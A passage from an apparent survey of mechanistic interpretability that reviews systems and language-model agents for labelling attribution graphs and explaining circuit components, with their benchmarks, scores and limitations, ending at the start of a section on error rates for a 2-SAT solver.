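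For more direct evidence, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before each attention and MLP layer. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit made it treat `return True` more like `while True`, which should be followed by a colon, but the colon's probability rose less steeply. Each edit changed a single hand-picked channel, so the results show that the dense model represents that information similarly, but not that it uses the rest of the sparse circuit.

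## Language models that annotate attribution graphs

In the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, people decided which features meant "Texas" and which meant "say Austin", and sorted them into supernodes by hand. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 automate this step by sorting the nodes of a finished attribution graph into supernodes and labeling each supernode in words. All three have been tested on prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, so their results are fairly easy to compare with the human reading.

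### ADAG: what drives a neuron and what it affects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that text examples and promoted tokens, the usual evidence for a label, are too local. A neuron may respond at one word because of something much earlier in the text, and it may affect an output many words later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained an MLP neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

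ADAG instead gives each MLP neuron an attribution profile, computed on a whole set of related prompts. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the input vector of token $i$ and $z_j$ the logit of candidate answer $j$, the two parts of the profile are

$$\text{input}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i},\qquad \text{output}_j=a\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a}.$$

The first part estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. The second estimates how much the neuron adds to each candidate answer.

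ADAG groups neurons by comparing each pair's input profiles (similarity $u$) and output profiles (similarity $v$). It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean, $2uv/(u+v)$. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words ($u=0.9$), but one tends to lower the answers that the other raises ($v=-0.3$). The ordinary average of $u$ and $v$ would be 0.3, but ADAG's combined similarity is zero, so the neurons are unlikely to share a supernode. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into the number of groups the researcher chooses, which was 64 for the capitals task.

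Language models write the labels. An explainer model receives the prompts with the group's most important words marked and proposes a description. A simulator model receives only the description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts how important each word is. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual importance values. ADAG scores descriptions of the group's outputs in the same way, and another model condenses both descriptions into a label of one to three words.

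Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight supernodes that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer. Four of the eight supernodes and the overall means were:

| Supernode | Input, human | Input, automatic | Output, human | Output, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
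| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automatic descriptions did about as well on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But each automatic score is the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same measure the table reports, and the simulator makes predictions on the same prompts the explainer was given. A description could therefore score well by listing what happens on those prompts.

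Next, Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to form the groups, then ablated each one. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. With the group labelled "capital city first token" ablated, it answered "Texas" (93.4%), much as Haiku did without its "capital" features. Ablating "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. On a prompt about a city in Georgia, only ablating "state name bias" made "Atlanta" more likely than "Georgia". These three labels fit the effects well. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect, and many of them had labels about unrelated places, such as "Hawaii Hilo". Some labels were also unstable. For example, the paper's appendix lists group 36 as "Los Angeles California" in one place and "state tokens" in another.

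The label "Dallas Texas" combines two concepts that people had put in separate supernodes, and the two-step explanation depends on that separation. None of ADAG's 25 groups for this prompt is for Texas alone. This may be because the profiles run all the way from the prompt's words to the answer. A neuron for Dallas, a neuron for Texas and a neuron that stores a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could all trace back to "Dallas" and raise "Austin". A description could predict these effects correctly without showing whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

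### Sorting descriptions in three passes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B with single-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, names supernodes and assigns features to them.
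2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding them to existing supernodes or leaving them out. It should rarely create a new supernode at this stage.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent supernodes, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions include some conventions that human analysts use. For example, "say Texas" must stay separate from "Texas", and how finely to group features depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, neighbouring southern states might share a supernode while Texas has its own.

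Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline with 15 graphs that people had annotated, for prompts such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:". They used two tests, both judged by a language model. In feature detection, the judge reads a description of a supernode and has to pick the one feature description out of ten that belongs to it. In text detection, the judge has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

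| Supernodes | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

The automatic supernodes' advantage in feature detection comes partly from how the test is designed. The pipeline groups features because their descriptions are similar, and the test then checks whether those descriptions are similar. People had also grouped features on other grounds, such as their role on the prompt. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features, which are easy to reject once the pipeline has grouped everything relevant. Text detection is less circular, and the human and automatic supernodes did about equally well on it. Two other judge models gave similar results,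 but changing the judge doesn't remove the circularity.

The capitals task has a more specific target, a supernode for the state or country that the prompt leaves unnamed. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-hop prompts, 50 about US states and 50 about countries, and the pipeline produced this supernode for 97 of them. In two of the three failures, the pipeline missed the relevant features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

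GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could presumably have filled in the missing step, that Dallas is in Texas, from its training, although it was instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions. The researchers therefore intervened on the supernodes. Setting one to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely, whether or not the model had originally been right. This shows that the features affect the answer, but it is a weaker test of the label "Texas" than the swaps on Haiku, because features for a memorized link to "Austin" would also pass it.

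The pipeline's results also depend on the units it describes. When Patel and colleagues ran it on MLP neurons, which ADAG uses, it placed only 21.6% of them in supernodes, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont supernode among the transcoder features but none among the neurons.

### Addition: high scores and uninformative labels

Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found two parallel routes for addition, one that computes the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the sum. The pipeline's labels described no such routes. For 114 + 405, they included "plus sign" and "digit token". A language model sorted all 1,885 labels by type and classified 65% as naming surface tokens and 29% as naming numbers to output. Only 12 labels, fewer than 1%, named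 any arithmetic mechanism.

Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A judge can easily match the label "plus sign" to passages with plus signs, and the label is accurate, but it doesn't help explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the structure of the computation. Gemma-2-2B may add differently from Haiku, but the labels hardly describe any other method either.

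The text examples are a likely cause. They had also misled Ameisen and colleagues about Haiku's addition features, until they plotted each feature's activity over all two-digit problems. ADAG had similar evidence when Arora and colleagues ran it on 10,000 two-digit additions in Llama, using 256 groups. Its labels were more specific. For example, the group labelled "sums near 42" was active mainly when the sum was around 40 or 140.

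Even these labels don't explain how Llama computes 18 + 24. Arora and colleagues tried both zeroing and doubling each group in that problem's graph, and the top answer was always 42. With "sums near 42" removed, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%, about the same as after most of the other ablations. The largest drop, to 70.3%, came from removing "correct large addition", although 42 is not a large sum. Other groups may compensate for a missing one, as in the IOI circuit, so the small effects don't prove the labels wrong. To find out, an analyst would need to hypothesize which groups do the same job and remove them together.

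### Probe prompts and entity swaps

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) label features by how they respond to new prompts. A language model writes four or five short variations on the original prompt, called probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace any label back to the threshold that produced it.

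One feature in the Dallas graph shows why the probes help. On the original prompt it is most active at "is", so it could be detecting that word. Across the probes it peaks at "is", "the" and "as", which regularly come just before "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". The rules give "say" labels only to features in layer 7 or later that consistently peak on function words. Features that peak on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes are named after that word.

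*automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the first version of the method, reported no interventions. It relied on two Neuronpedia scores that measure how much of a graph's influence passes through the labelled features. As the post points out, these scores hardly depend on how the features are grouped, because they reflect which features the analyst includes. On the Dallas prompt, the current version of the method scores higher than a human annotation on both, but it includes 458 features, compared with about twenty in the human annotation.

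The later paper tests the groups by swapping entities. To make the model treat a question about Indiana's capital as one about Minnesota's, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the Indiana supernodes and added the features that their method had grouped under Minnesota. A swap counted as successful if the first part of the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. They ran about 45,000 interventions on Gemma-2-2B (the figure is 44,596 in the paper and 45,596 in the conference abstract). As a control, they repeated the swaps with random features from outside the relevant supernodes, matching the number of features in each layer.

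| Question | Pairs of entities | Success with labelled supernodes | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The success rates are best-case results, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. With only the state and capital supernodes and a fixed strength, the rate for capitals was 43.6%. They also searched over strengths for the random features, but tried only three sets per pair. Even so, the gap on capitals and books is far too large for the extra attempts to explain. Choosing the most influential features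 regardless of their labels did little better than chance, with a success rate of 4.2% on capitals.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their labels with the human annotation of the Dallas graph. They used each set of labels to choose the Texas features, then tried to redirect questions about the 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the human labels. When they shuffled the human labels among the same features, they succeeded for none, which is good evidence that the labels carry useful information. However, the human annotation required far fewer added features, averaging four per attempt compared with 96.5 for the automatic one.

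Failed swaps can expose a wrong label. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change a question about the founder of the company behind Windows into one about Oculus, the model produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. They suspect that the supernode labelled as the company represents the product. In another case, "Kansas" features led to Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The explanations for both failures are guesses made after the fact, but a list of matching text would not have revealed either mistake.

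A successful swap shows that a set of features can push the model towards an answer, but it leaves much of the computation unexplained. Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have identified the full mechanism. All four kinds of question also share the same two-step structure, with the steps specified in advance.

### Paths, context and follow-up tests

Each system automates a different part of the human reading.

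| | ADAG | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for grouping | effects of the prompt's words on a neuron, and of the neuron on the answers | descriptions based on text examples and promoted tokens | responses to new prompts |
| Use of links between features when grouping | only as part of the total effect | none | none |
| Intervention after labelling | ablate or double each group | suppress or double the middle step | swap one entity for another |

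The most serious omission is the paths between features. Haiku's analysts needed the graph's edges to distinguish the route through Texas from the direct shortcut. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores these edges, along with each feature's layer and position in the prompt. ADAG draws edges between its finished groups, but readers must work out the steps from them. All three systems also share a limitation of attribution graphs, which don't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

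The systems handle context better, though only partly. Probe prompting labels a feature that peaks at "is" as "say capital", which is similar to Haiku's "say Austin" label. But it applies its rules to each feature separately, whereas an analyst also considers the surrounding features.

The interventions come after the labels are final, and none of the systems uses the results to revise the labels. In the study of rhyming couplets, by contrast, the researchers built a second graph after their first interventions. Birardi and Paulo suggest moving toward this approach by using prompts that differ from the original in one easily confused detail, and an agent that chooses each probe based on the last result. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) already uses agents to answer questions about a model by following its attribution graph from node to node.

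## AI agents that explain circuit components

In two 2026 studies, language model agents run their own experiments on a component and revise their explanation when the results contradict it, which the systems that annotate attribution graphs do not do. Both studies start from circuits that other researchers had already located, so they test only the explanation step.

### An agent with an analyst's tools

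Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent studies one attention head or MLP layer at a time. It starts with 20 prompts for the task, together with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of them, and then repeats three steps:

1. It analyses the latest results.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that could explain them.
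3. It requests experiments and gives a purpose for each, and a separate program runs them.

The agent can request attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, on the original prompts or on prompts it writes. Its instructions require some patching. It stops when it considers one hypothesis established, after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then groups the finished descriptions by function, without further experiments.

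In one published run, an agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, a name mover in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The first results showed the head attending to the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent then tried sentences with "talked to" and "listened to" to find out whether this depended on giving. It also swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that name as the recipient, and does so only for human names.

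This account describes the head's behaviour on the task fairly well, but it attributes the choice of recipient to head 9.9. Wang and colleagues had traced that choice to the S-inhibition heads, which change where the name movers attend. An agent is unlikely to discover this if it studies each component separately and can patch only a component's whole output. The agent also concluded that the head carries structural information rather than a name's identity, because patching did not transfer specific names. The copy tests in the IOI study contradict that conclusion. Patching a single name mover is a weak test because the other name movers still write the original name.

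### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's answers with published explanations of six circuits.

| Model | Behaviour | Groups in the published account | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 Small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers |
| GPT-2 Small | Completing a three-letter acronym | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 Medium | Recalling the colour of a listed object | 3 | 27 heads |
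| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Recalling which object is in a box | 4 | 64 heads |

A second language model, GPT-5, acted as judge by matching the agent's description of each component to the published group description that fitted best. The agent scored a point if the component belonged to that group. The researchers scored the agent's group descriptions in a similar way, and separately measured how much the components in its groups overlapped with those in the published groups.

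For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.1 a fixed set of results from the same tools, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching, and asked it for a description in a single pass. Both systems' descriptions were fairly close to the published accounts but did not consistently match them. The agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as the single pass.

The scoring may hide some of the difference between the agent and the single pass. A judge choosing among a few descriptions can pick the right one even if the agent's account contains errors, as its account of head 9.9 does. On greater-than, the two published groups are the heads and the MLP layers, so an agent could reproduce the grouping without any experiment. The scores also give no credit for testing a hypothesis on new prompts, which the agent did often and the single pass could not do. The comparison shows that standard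 tool outputs are usually enough to place a component in a known category. It provides little evidence about which system would do better on a circuit whose categories nobody has worked out.

### Published labels that fit only some cases

Some of the agent's disagreements with published accounts raised doubts about the published labels. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

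This doesn't prove the original label wrong, because the earlier study described the head's role on IOI prompts. Head 1.4 in the docstring model similarly behaved like a previous-token head in only some contexts. But an analyst who relied on the original label would wrongly predict head 2.6's main attention target on most ordinary text.

In LLaMA-7B, tests on the box task itself raised similar doubts. The prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with "Box F contains the". In the published account, 40 "value fetcher" heads attend to the right object and copy it. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 gave the right object their highest attention less than half the time. For five of them, the logit lens gave a wrong object from the prompt as the top token in more than half of the examples. With several objects to choose from, a head can favour the right one only slightly and still help when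 the outputs of many heads are added together, in which case the label describes the group better than the individual heads.

### Recall, guessing and experimental evidence

An agent can also match a published explanation by reciting it from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed the correct layer and head numbers for the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It made a few mistakes, such as adding two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized much of the circuit.

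The memorization was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the experiments and rarely used the paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which might have suggested that it was working them out. On the box task, Claude said it didn't know the circuit but guessed a high-level procedure close to the published one. Language models solve many of these tasks in similar ways, so an informed guess can be mostly right.

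To separate recall from reasoning, the researchers corrupted the experimental results on the IOI task. If $r$ is a tool's real output and $r_{\text{shuffled}}$ the same numbers in random order, the system received

$$(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha\,r_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

A system that relied only on memory should do equally well at every noise level $\alpha$. Accuracy hardly changed up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.7, then dropped sharply for both the agent and the single pass, so both systems were using the evidence.

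The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the systems may have remembered the circuit or recognized the real pattern despite the noise. If a head places 80% of its attention on the right name, at least 32% would still appear there in every prompt at $\alpha=0.6$, while the shuffled part could land on a different word each time. The real pattern would therefore remain visible across ten prompts. The sharp drop doesn't rule out memory either, because a system that remembers the circuit may still abandon the right answer when the results contradict it. Testing on unpublished circuits avoids the problem of memory more reliably.

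### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same when one head's weights replace the other's. They swapped each pair of heads in two ways, once exchanging the query and key weights (where a head attends) and once the value and output weights (what it writes). If $J_{KQ}$ and $J_{OV}$ are the Jensen–Shannon divergences (a symmetric measure of how much the model's predictions changed) after these swaps, the distance between two heads is

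$$d=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{J_{KQ}}+\sqrt{J_{OV}}\right).$$

A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1. A head with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$ scores 0.33, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own scores below zero.

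The test covers only attention heads. The greater-than task has only one group of heads, so the results cover the other five tasks. For the agent and the single pass, the table gives the average over repeated runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Behaviour | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
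| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

Both systems' groupings scored higher than random ones in every case, and the published groupings scored at least as high on average as either system's. On every task except IOI in Pythia-160M, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones. An analyst could therefore run an agent several times and keep the highest-scoring grouping.

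The published groups' scores are low too, especially for coloured objects. Either those heads don't share functions as closely as the labels suggest, or the swap test misses some of what they share. Two heads may perform the same function while reading from and writing to different directions in the residual stream, and swapping their weights would then break both. Heads that hardly matter could also look similar because swapping them changes little. The test evaluates only the grouping, so a coherent group can still have the wrong description. It doesn't detect memorization either, since an agent that recalled the published groups would get the same score as they do.

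### A benchmark with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests on small transformers whose circuits are known by design, instead of on published circuits. A compiler had turned short programs into transformer weights, and other researchers had then retrained the models to make the weights look more natural while each component kept its assigned job. Khan and colleagues matched each component to the line of the program it implements and described its role, producing a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. They left out two IOI circuits because agents might remember them.

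In one example, the model reads a list of letters and returns the fraction of letters so far that are "x" at each position. For "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer detects whether each letter is "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results over the letters so far.

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), follows a fixed sequence for each component:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes Python code and summarizes the results. For the MLP layer above, the output for "x" differed from the output for other letters by about 2.65, while the other letters differed from each other by less than 0.1.
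2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a role that could turn out to be false, here that the layer is a detector for "x".
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention and runs it. Replacing the layer's output for "x" with its output for another letter changed the answer almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.
4. **Decide.** The agent accepts or rejects the hypothesis, and has instructions to reject it if the result is ambiguous. After a rejection it proposes another, up to three in total.

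After studying every component, HyVE gives each a one-sentence description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator". It then infers the whole circuit's task. Two language models scored the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score for each. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

| Model running HyVE | Right tag | Description quality (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without error |
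|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores overstate the agents' performance. Only two of the five tags apply to attention heads, and the other three apply to MLP layers, so someone who always chose "aggregator" for a head and "mapper" for an MLP layer would be right 64% of the time without running anything. The description scores are more informative, and they show that even the best models often got part of a component's role wrong. The circuits are also small, averaging fewer than two components. The three commercial models cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit to run.

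### Where the loop fails

Forming hypotheses was not the agents' main difficulty. A human rater checked the hypotheses for 17 components. Those from the three commercial models almost always followed from the agent's own observations, and scored an average of 1.94 out of 2. Qwen scored 1.41 because it often added details it had not observed.

The plans for testing the hypotheses were weaker. On the same scale, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71, although the two human raters agreed less on these scores than on those for the final descriptions. In one weak plan, an agent proposed to ablate the averaging head from the "x" example and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. This test would show that the model needs the head, but not whether the head attends equally to all earlier letters or prefers the "x"s. One of the published descriptions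 of this head wrongly claims that it favours "x", when it attends equally to every letter.

Khan and colleagues also found that the agents made many simple coding errors, such as giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the software library, and miscounting positions because of the start-of-text token. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed, and it left more components unresolved than the other two commercial models. Better tools could fix many of these problems without any improvement in the models' reasoning. A weak validation plan is harder to fix because the code still runs and returns a result that looks like confirmation.

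Removing the validation stage lowered the share of tasks described correctly by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The drop was small for GPT-5.4 and Qwen partly because an agent can often work out the task from the example inputs and outputs alone. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same information HyVE received but no prescribed steps. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened causally in only 15 of the 31 cases. It relied on observation in 12 and never loaded the model in the other 4. An analyst who checked only the final answers would not notice these differences in method.

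### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Tests on compiled programs don't show whether agents can explain a model that learned its own procedure, so Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on a circuit that other researchers had located in Llama-3-8B. The circuit computes sums such as "12+30+7=" and has ten components. Five are heads that carry the three numbers to the last token, some of them only as backups, and one is an MLP layer that contributes to the calculation. The researchers deliberately included four others that look important but aren't needed. For one of these, the last MLP layer, the logit lens shows the right answer among the top five tokens in 57% of prompts. Without that layer, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%.

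| Model running HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had given the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered. A high score on small compiled circuits therefore doesn't guarantee good explanations of a naturally trained model. This test covered only ten components from one circuit, so the ranking of the models could easily change on another circuit.

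Claude's work on head 16.1 is the best example of the loop of hypothesis and test. Claude first hypothesized that this head is a main carrier of the third number. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that it is a backup. To test this, Claude removed it along with the two other heads that carry the third number, and accuracy fell much further than when only those two were removed. Khan and colleagues had found the same thing by hand, with accuracy of 41% without the other two heads and 12% without all three.

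### Newer agents

The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four agents, run on Claude Opus 4.7, that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, checks the results and revises the work. The system also locates the components itself, though people still set the research goal and the criteria for success. In Pythia-1B, it looked for heads that help the model keep facts apart from a person's mistaken beliefs. When it removed head 4.1, accuracy at reporting what the person believes fell from 86% to 34%, and general text prediction hardly changed. When it removed three other heads, accuracy at reporting the facts fell from 78% to 21%, while accuracy at reporting the belief rose to 100%. These results clearly distinguish the role of head 4.1 from that of the other three, but ablations alone don't show what each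 head reads and writes.

Other recent work tests whether models can interpret a network directly from its weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell which game a small network had learned to play. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that in another of the paper's experiments, Astra used Python to analyse small character-level transformers and correctly identified the copying heads in all three cases, without running the networks. Astra multiplied weight matrices, a method from Elhage and colleagues that the prompt had not mentioned. This is circuit analysis of trained models, though copying heads are among the best-known kinds of component.

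Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found a sharp difference between networks written by a model and trained networks. Astra had written a network that plays the game Breakout, setting only 815 of its 20,486 weights to nonzero values. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated these weights back into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

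Astra reliably recovered where things were on the board in three networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained on new games, but it missed most of the rules. For a Whac-A-Mole game, it found the nine holes and named the game every time, but wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to choose the "do nothing" action to hit the mole. Astra could not have answered from memory, because the networks were new, and its accuracy on the earlier networks had fallen to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. It could read the layout from the first layer's weights, but to find the rules it had to understand how the layers work together.

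None of these tests used the two circuit benchmarks, so they don't show how much the newest models would improve on the earlier scores. More elaborate tools may not help by themselves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not yet given interpretability agents a clear advantage. *WeightBench* (2026) tracks the computations an agent performs on a network's weights during evaluation, so that trial and error can't be mistaken for analysis.

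### The steps that people still do

In both circuit studies, people chose the behaviour and the prompts, and supplied a circuit already known to matter. The agents can take over much of the routine work on each component, such as reading attention patterns, proposing a role and writing new prompts. A person still has to check whether each intervention could have distinguished the proposed role from its closest alternative, because agents with otherwise reasonable hypotheses made mistakes there. HyVE also keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation when all three attempts fail, so a reviewer needs to see which descriptions never passed a test. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for this reason.

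Neither study measured how well an agent explains the way components work together. Haklay and colleagues scored the roles of single components and groups. HyVE writes a short account of how information flows through the circuit, but Khan and colleagues scored only its description of the task. The description "returns the fraction of letters that are x" omits how the model computes that fraction. Claude's discovery of the backup head in Llama-3-8B shows that an agent can sometimes establish how one component depends on others. For a circuit like IOI, an analyst would still have to combine the separate descriptions into a procedure and test it on inputs where it predicts that the model will make a mistake.

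## Forms of algorithmic explanation

After testing a role for every component, an analyst still has to decide what form the explanation should take. Studies so far have used the term "explanation" for labelled diagrams, single-prompt traces and short programs. These forms differ in how many inputs they cover and in what evidence would count against them.

| Form | Example | What it predicts | What would count against it |
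|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels joined by a flow diagram | the heads of the IOI circuit | where each head attends, and which later heads change when an analyst patches it | a head that behaves differently on prompts of the same kind |
| Execution trace | Dallas, Texas, Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku | how the answer to that one prompt changes when an analyst alters a step | a swap that doesn't produce the expected answer |
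| Program | averaging over open brackets | the output on every input it covers, including mistakes | one input on which the network does something else |
| High-level causal model | XOR built from two simpler gates | the output after an analyst replaces an intermediate value | different outputs from algorithm and network after the same replacement |
| Collection of heuristics | the neurons of the greater-than circuit | which prompts suffer when an analyst removes one rule | equal damage to prompts that the rule doesn't cover |
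| Accuracy proof | "attend to the largest number and copy it" | a minimum accuracy over all inputs | a guarantee too weak to be useful |

A flow diagram is the least precise of these forms. The IOI diagram shows that some heads weaken attention to a repeated name, but not by how much, so it can't be used to predict the output for prompts in which both names repeat. A program has to produce an output for those prompts, which makes it easier to refute. But a program can produce all the right outputs by steps that the network doesn't use, as with the toy models that matched or counted. To rule this out, an analyst has to connect the program's variables to the network's activations.

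### Matching variables to activations

A high-level causal model is an algorithm together with a map from its variables to activations. Several algorithms compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One computes $P$ = ($a$ or $b$) and $Q$ = not ($a$ and $b$), and outputs ($P$ and $Q$). Another computes $R$ = ($a$ and not $b$) and $S$ = ($b$ and not $a$), and outputs ($R$ or $S$). Both give the same output for all four combinations of inputs.

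An interchange intervention can distinguish them. Suppose an analyst thinks that a certain neuron stores $Q$. The analyst runs the network on (1, 1), where $Q$ and the output are both 0, but gives the neuron its activation from (0, 0), where $Q$ is 1. If the neuron stores $Q$, the output should change to 1, because $P$ is still 1. If it stores $R$ or $S$, the output should stay 0, because $R$ and $S$ are both 0 on (0, 0).

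Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree after such swaps. It is the usual test in causal abstraction, a general theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Méloux and colleagues point out that analysts usually have to estimate this accuracy from a sample of inputs, and that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to try.

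Causal scrubbing, the standard that the weight-sparse circuits only partly met, instead swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, so the output should not change. If the neuron stores only $Q$, its activations on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are interchangeable. If swapping them changes the output, the neuron carries something else that later layers use.

Both methods judge an explanation mainly by the network's final output. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) object that this doesn't directly check whether the explanation's intermediate steps match the network's.

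### Four error rates for a 2-SAT solver

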